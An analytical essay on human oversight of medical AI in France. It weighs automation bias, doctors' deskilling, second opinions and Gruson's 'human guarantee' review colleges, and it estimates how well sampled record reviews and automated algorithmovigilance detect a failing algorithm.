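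Maxwell also lists obstacles to effective control:

- whether the reviewer has access to additional information
- a "paradox of performance"
- automation bias, which he links to boredom, cognitive limits and time pressure
- a bias that comes from responsibility
- confusion over who does which task
- explanations that cut both ways

Access to additional information may be the most important of these in medicine. A radiologist who sees only the image the algorithm analysed has to be better at reading images than the algorithm to catch its errors, but one who also knows that the patient has lost ten kilos can catch an error without being the better reader.

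A warning from the US health research agency AHRQ helps explain the paradox of performance. If an AI model rarely makes mistakes, clinicians may become less vigilant and miss the few it does make. Reviewers also get less practice at catching errors as the tool improves.

Clinicians who use AI may also lose the skill they need to check it. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied colonoscopies done without AI at four Polish endoscopy centres, before and after the centres began using AI to find polyps. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of these patients before the change and 22.4% after it. The study was observational, so a change in the patients or in the doctors' workload could explain part of the fall. If the effect is real, using AI gradually weakens doctors' ability to supervise it, a problem for the human guarantee that Gruson did not raise with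 the deputies in 2018.

Maxwell recommends first deciding what the human is there for, then testing the human and the machine together. Catching errors is only one purpose. A patient may also want another person to listen to them, and somebody has to answer for the decision. A doctor who corrects nothing may still serve these other two purposes, which the 1,000-case calculation leaves out. But a hospital should not tell patients that such a doctor makes the algorithm safer.

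In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), the legal and technology scholar Ben Green examined 41 policies and argued that people are mostly unable to do the oversight those policies expect of them. He thinks these policies therefore do harm, because they give governments a reason to adopt flawed algorithms and shift the blame to the staff who use them. He wants agencies to show, before they use an algorithm, that it is suitable and that the proposed oversight works.

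Green's view has some experimental support. In a 2019 laboratory study that Barot describes, Green and a colleague asked people to estimate the risk that defendants would reoffend. Participants who saw an algorithm's suggestion still did worse than the algorithm, and they could not judge how well either they or the algorithm had done.

Green was writing about government algorithms, and his argument needs some adjustment for medicine because device makers must meet European requirements before sale, so human review isn't the only safeguard. But Gruson offered the human guarantee partly as a way to open the health system to AI without heavy regulation, so Green's criticism applies more strongly to it than to a rule meant only to restrict AI. If the promise of supervision makes a hospital more willing to buy a tool, the hospital needs evidence that its doctors can supervise the tool.

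### Training and the second doctor

One of Gruson's two replies to the button-pusher problem was training. In 2018 he told the deputies that, the following year, medical schools would introduce a module on algorithms for first-year students and AI would become a priority in doctors' continuing education. He accepted that France had fallen behind.

A recent trial shows the limits of this reply. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* describes how researchers gave six fictional cases to 44 doctors who had completed a 20-hour course on AI. The doctors could consult ChatGPT, and about 70% did. One group received error-free advice, and the other received advice with clinically significant errors that the researchers had planted. The second group reasoned significantly less well.

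Trained doctors can therefore still be misled by an algorithm's errors. But the trial had no untrained group for comparison, so the course may still have helped. The course also covered AI in general, while Maxwell's first condition requires something closer to practice in catching a particular tool's mistakes.

Gruson's other reply was a second opinion by telemedicine, which he expected to help the first doctor view the machine's output more critically. The idea reappears in *IA et santé* (2024), a report from the French think tank Terra Nova, which recommends telemedicine and teleradiology "de garantie humaine" ("human guarantee"), with a rigorous and traceable protocol for specialist review. Telemedicine would also give patients easier access to a specialist diagnosis, a benefit even if the specialist never corrects the AI.

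Second opinions have a weakness as a defence against automation bias. Doctors usually ask for them when in doubt, and a doctor who has deferred to a convincing algorithm may have no doubt. Doctors could therefore fail to refer the cases that most need a specialist.

Even when the specialist receives the case, the second opinion may not be independent. In the invented example, attentive reviewers miss 20 of the 50 errors. A second doctor who independently catches 60% of those would leave 8. But if the second doctor sees the same AI output and finds the same wrong answers convincing, nearly all 20 could remain in files that two doctors have signed.

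Removing the AI's answer from the file would not be enough if the first doctor's diagnosis stayed in it. Barot describes a 2021 experiment by Gaube and colleagues, who gave doctors diagnostic advice labelled as coming from either an AI or a human. The quality of the doctors' diagnoses depended on the quality of the advice, whichever label it carried. A specialist may therefore follow a colleague's wrong diagnosis as readily as one from the AI, even if the colleague took it from the AI.

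Barot suggests that these doctors may have been swayed because they had no chance to form their own view first, rather than because they trusted machines. If so, the specialist should record a diagnosis from the scan and the patient's history before seeing what the algorithm and the first doctor concluded.

Recording a first answer is not complete protection, because the doctors in Chanda and colleagues' study did so and still gave up a correct answer in 17 of 48 cases. The two doctors would also have to keep the original opinion on file and discuss any disagreement, instead of letting the specialist quietly revise that opinion. This would take more specialist time than a quick confirmation, which would add little beyond the second signature.

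## Can hospitals staff review colleges, and would a college notice a failing algorithm?

A human guarantee college partly answers the rubber-stamping objection, because its members meet at a set time to review past cases rather than leaving the check to one hurried doctor. But hospitals may not have the staff for it, and a college that reads a few dozen records at a time may not notice that an algorithm is getting worse. Both doubts concern Gruson's proposal rather than French law.

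### What the college does

Gruson described the college to deputies in 2018 and again in 2019. A hospital could set up its own, or a whole area could share one. According to the Assemblée nationale record, in 2019 he gave the example of the Pitié-Salpêtrière, a very large Paris hospital. Doctors and other care staff who use the algorithm would sit on the college alongside patients.

Every two or three months, the college would take 20 or 30 records of cases handled with AI. Some would come from adverse events, which staff would report using set criteria such as medical seriousness or risk factors. The college would draw others at random, which matters because staff can't report errors they haven't noticed. The members would then reassess each case themselves.

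Over time, these judgements would build a record of the algorithm's behaviour, so the hospital could see whether a learning algorithm was changing. In the 2018 version, the college would also judge whether doctors were handing their decisions over to the machine. Patient representatives can help more with questions like this than with reading a scan. They might ask whether anyone told the patient about the algorithm.

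Gruson's description does not include how many people sit on the college or whether it can suspend a tool. The second gap is more serious, because a college that can only recommend changes may find errors without stopping them.

### How much would 30 records reveal?

If 2% of an algorithm's outputs are seriously wrong, and the college draws all its records at random and never misjudges a case, it would find at least one error in about 45% of sessions with 30 records and about 33% of sessions with 20. In most sessions, the college would therefore find nothing wrong with the algorithm. These figures are calculated from the stated assumptions, not taken from a real college.

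To tell whether the algorithm is getting worse, the college has to compare error counts over time. At the fullest pace Gruson suggested, it would read 180 records a year and expect three or four errors. If the error rate doubled to 4%, it would expect about seven. But seven errors can also occur by chance in an ordinary year, so the college needs a higher threshold for raising an alarm. A threshold of eight errors would give about a 3% chance of a false alarm each year, but the college would notice the doubling only about 43% of the time.

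Adverse-event reports would improve these odds because they can come from any of the algorithm's cases. If the algorithm handles 10,000 cases a year, a doubling of the serious error rate means 400 serious errors instead of 200. Even if staff report only one in ten, the reports rise from about 20 to about 40, which is hard to miss. This works only if staff keep reporting the same share of errors. If doctors come to trust the algorithm and look less closely, reports could fall while errors rise.

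The college would also learn much more about missed tumours if it started with patients who turned out to have cancer and checked how the algorithm had assessed their earlier scans. At the rate of cancers found in the MASAI screening trial, 180 records drawn at random would include about one woman with cancer, so the college would learn almost nothing about missed tumours from them. Starting with known cancers would delay the review, however, since some missed cancers are found only months or years later.

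A third option is for hospitals that use the same tool to pool their random samples. But pooling can hide a problem at just one hospital, such as a new scanner whose images the algorithm reads badly.

| What the college counts in a year | Change to detect | Alarm level | Chance of a false alarm | Chance of noticing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Errors in 180 random records | Error rate rises from 2% to 4% | 8 errors | 3% | 43% |
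| Errors in 540 random records from three hospitals | Error rate rises from 2% to 4% | 18 errors | 3% | 81% |
| Missed cancers in 180 records of patients with cancer | Miss rate rises from 5% to 10% | 15 misses | 4% | 80% |
| Staff reports from 10,000 cases, one error in ten reported | Error rate rises from 2% to 4% | 29 reports | 3% | 97% |

Reviewers also make mistakes, especially if they have already seen the AI's answer. If they caught only 60% of serious errors, their chance of finding one in a session of 30 records would fall from 45% to about 30%.

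Small samples are even worse at detecting bias against particular groups. At the 2019 hearing, the deputy Anne-France Brunet asked whether a college could act as a safeguard when hospitals use an algorithm on people its designers had left out. Serge Uzan, the doctors' representative, considered this kind of bias among the most serious. His example was an algorithm tested on American women, whose diet and past treatments differ from those of European women. If one patient in ten belongs to a neglected group, 180 random records will include about 18 from that group. Even if the algorithm is wrong in 10% of those cases, the college will see about two such errors a year and could easily attribute them to chance. To detect the bias, it would have to sample the group deliberately.

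A college would be much better at catching a severe failure. If the error rate jumped from 2% to 10%, a college reviewing 30 records in a single session would find at least one error about 96% of the time, and the yearly alarm would almost certainly go off.

### Who would do the work?

If a college meets six times a year and its five members each review 30 records at each meeting, at 15 minutes per record, it would spend 225 person-hours a year on one tool. A hospital with 20 tools would need 4,500 hours, or nearly three full-time posts, plus time to select the records, write up the results and follow up on corrections.

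A large university hospital could probably staff a review college, although some of the hours would have to come from specialists who are also needed for patients. A small clinic would have fewer tools to review, but it might have only one radiologist, who would be reviewing their own cases.

The reading time depends heavily on how the college divides the work. If one qualified member read each record and the others joined only for disputed cases, it would take 45 hours a year per tool, but the review would again depend on one person. Two independent readers would need 90 hours in total, which seems a reasonable compromise.

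AI could free up some of this time. A hospital that saved as much reading time as the MASAI trial did could spend part of it on review, but would have to set that part aside before using it to see more patients. One of Ethik-IA's five keys, which Terra Nova quotes, would similarly use part of the efficiency gains from AI to train staff and support them through the change, though it does not mention colleges.

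Twenty tools is an assumption, and the number will vary between hospitals. The Saint-Joseph hospital group in Paris started its college with three tools. The official count may also miss much of the AI that staff use, and a college can't draw a random sample from tools that the hospital doesn't know about. Teston cites a survey in which 91% of health professionals said they used AI in their practice, but only 24% of those users had a secure tool supervised by their organisation. At the Nancy university hospital, staff connected to personal generative AI tools 440,000 times in August 2025, according to Renner and colleagues.

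### What have existing colleges found?

Gruson told Le Quotidien du Médecin that about a dozen human guarantee schemes were already in place, in fields including dentistry, radiology, pathology, laboratory biology and pharmacy. He describes some of them in a 2024 report for the think tank Terra Nova, written with Mélanie Heard, the head of its health section.

The first college supervises Oralien, an image-recognition tool for dental care that a pilot programme introduced in 48 care homes. Dentists appointed by the Union française pour la santé bucco-dentaire, an oral health organisation, re-examine records the AI has processed. The scheme also provides for proposed corrections and a yearly assessment. Reviews were held every three months at first and are now held every six, a change the report attributes to the results observed.

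The report does not give those results, so it is hard to judge whether the change was justified. A few clean reviews would be weak grounds for it. Even if an algorithm were seriously wrong in 5% of cases, about one in five reviews of 30 records would find no serious errors. If the error rate doubled from 2% to 4%, a college that read 30 records twice a year would notice only about 22% of the time, with the same 3% risk of a false alarm.

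At the Saint-Joseph college, a working group instead drew up a common grid for assessing its three tools, which score prescriptions, help detect fractures on X-rays and help with emergency department billing. The grid covers safety, ethics, benefits, patient information and alternative procedures. It may help the hospital manage its tools, but it is closer to a checklist than to the fresh judgement of individual records that Gruson described to Parliament.

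None of these accounts reports how many errors a college has found. Gruson told Le Quotidien du Médecin that one of the main lessons from the colleges was that supervision helps professionals adjust their own practice. This benefit doesn't depend on large samples, but it is not evidence that a college would notice a failing algorithm.

Ethik-IA also launched a label for human oversight of AI in February 2023 with the Digital Medical Hub, a spin-off of the AP-HP, the Paris public hospital group. French Healthcare's *The Digital Medical Hub of the AP-HP and Ethik IA* (2023) reports that the label will apply to all health innovations the hub develops within the AP-HP. Gruson did not expect compliance to be a heavy burden because, he said, oversight mechanisms generally existed already and only needed to be strengthened, formalised and made traceable for an audit. Traceability would help an auditor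 check that reviews took place, but it would not show whether the reviewers examined the cases carefully. A hospital therefore shouldn't treat the label as proof that an algorithm is safe.

Gruson's side has a stake in how people see these schemes. Ethik-IA, a company since 2019, helped design the label, audited Oralien with the law firm Vatier, and worked with Saint-Joseph on its college. The Terra Nova report then presents these projects as examples and calls for public support for more of them. This is a good reason to want error counts from somebody independent, though it doesn't make the accounts wrong.

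### Who would pay?

Gruson's first answer to the objection about cost is that people should supervise AI only at critical points. This could spare a hospital from reviewing every stage of every tool. It does little for the sampling problem, because a college must still read just as many records to notice a change.

His second answer is guidance led by the HAS, which could save each hospital from inventing its own method. The HAS also has some influence over manufacturers because, according to Terra Nova, its criteria for assessing AI devices before the public health insurance system covers them have included the human guarantee since 2020. Teston reports that the new guide from the HAS and the CNIL suggests organisations with few resources rely on scientific publications, the experience of others and partnerships with other institutions. Small hospitals could likewise share a college, which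 Gruson's 2018 description already allowed.

The Terra Nova report adds two funding proposals. The first would pay for the medical time spent building supervision methods and develop platforms that record human checks. The second would extend colleges to all hospitals and to local networks of community health professionals, with support through the quality indicators used to assess them.

Neither proposal includes a cost estimate for a college. Paying doctors to design a review method is also different from paying them to read records every two months. The report suggests a budget of about €300 million over two years for five pilot care pathways that use AI. The pilots could include payment for a doctor to check the AI's output, but this would fund individual review rather than colleges.

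Quality indicators could help if they measured how many records a college reviewed and what action was taken on errors. These would be harder to satisfy with a formality than an indicator that recorded only whether a hospital had a college, which would reward hospitals for holding meetings.

Hospitals could use existing committees, which would be cheaper. In their draft of the guide, Renner and colleagues want hospitals' medical, quality and patient committees to discuss AI. They also suggest analysing adverse events in morbidity and mortality reviews, where staff discuss complications and deaths. These meetings already bring together many of the right people, but they start from harm somebody has noticed, so the hospital would still need random checks for unnoticed errors.

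### Are there better ways to watch an algorithm?

Some scholars who distrust individual reviewers want institutions to play a larger part in oversight. In *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence* (2023), Johann Laux argues that institutions should plan for failures by human overseers, who may lack competence or have bad incentives. His principles, drawn from democratic theory, include collective decisions, periodic mandates and transparency.

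A college meets the first of these principles, but Gruson's description doesn't provide for limited terms or published results. It also puts users of the algorithm on the panel that reviews it. These users know the tool well but may be reluctant to find fault with their own department, so including a few members from another hospital would help.

Ben Green, who studied policies on government algorithms, also prefers institutional oversight, but he wants it to start before an agency adopts an algorithm, with a public review of the agency's reasons for adopting it. A college starts its reviews only once the algorithm is in use. Both scholars write about human oversight in general, and their arguments support a collective check more than they support Gruson's version of it.

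Software can also monitor an algorithm's performance. In 2021 the American doctor Peter Embí proposed "algorithmovigilance", which means monitoring algorithms much as medicines are monitored after they go on sale. *L'algorithmovigilance expliquée simplement* (2026) explains that this is necessary because a tool can become less reliable, often without anyone noticing, when the patients, the medical practice or the place of use changes. For example, a sepsis detection model widely used in the United States performed much worse than expected when researchers tested it in a hospital other than its developer's.

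Unlike a college, automated monitoring can cover every case. Suppose an algorithm normally flags 8% of scans as suspicious and this falls to 4% after a software update. In 1,000 scans, the number of flags falls from about 80 to about 40, a drop that a busy hospital could detect within days. A college reviewing 30 records would expect one or two flags instead of two or three.

But this count doesn't show whether the algorithm has started missing tumours or the hospital is seeing healthier patients. Renner and colleagues suggest tracking how often staff correct the AI's false positives, but if corrections become rarer, the algorithm may have improved or the doctors may have stopped checking. Someone has to look at the cases to find out, so the draft also recommends regular audits, particularly of cases the AI missed, and performance checks after major updates or changes in the patient population.

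A hospital with limited staff should use software to monitor all cases and have the college examine those behind any unusual change, because software would be better at detecting a possible problem and the college would be better at finding its cause. The college would still need to review some randomly chosen records, because an algorithm can flag the usual number of patients but pick the wrong ones.

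Pooling results across hospitals would require national organisation, and France now has a body that could help. The advisory committee on the use of AI in health first met on 18 November 2026, and according to Teston, its tasks include organising "algorithmo-vigilance" for AI already in use. Its members represent hospitals, community health professionals and patients. Companies take part in the preparatory work but do not sit on the committee, to prevent conflicts of interest.

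The committee advises the public authorities, so it is unlikely to re-examine patient records itself. It could still recommend a common definition of a serious error and a single place to send the results. Renner and colleagues found that the reporting route was still unclear for AI that is neither a medical device nor classed as high-risk. For this reporting to work, colleges would have to publish or share their error counts.
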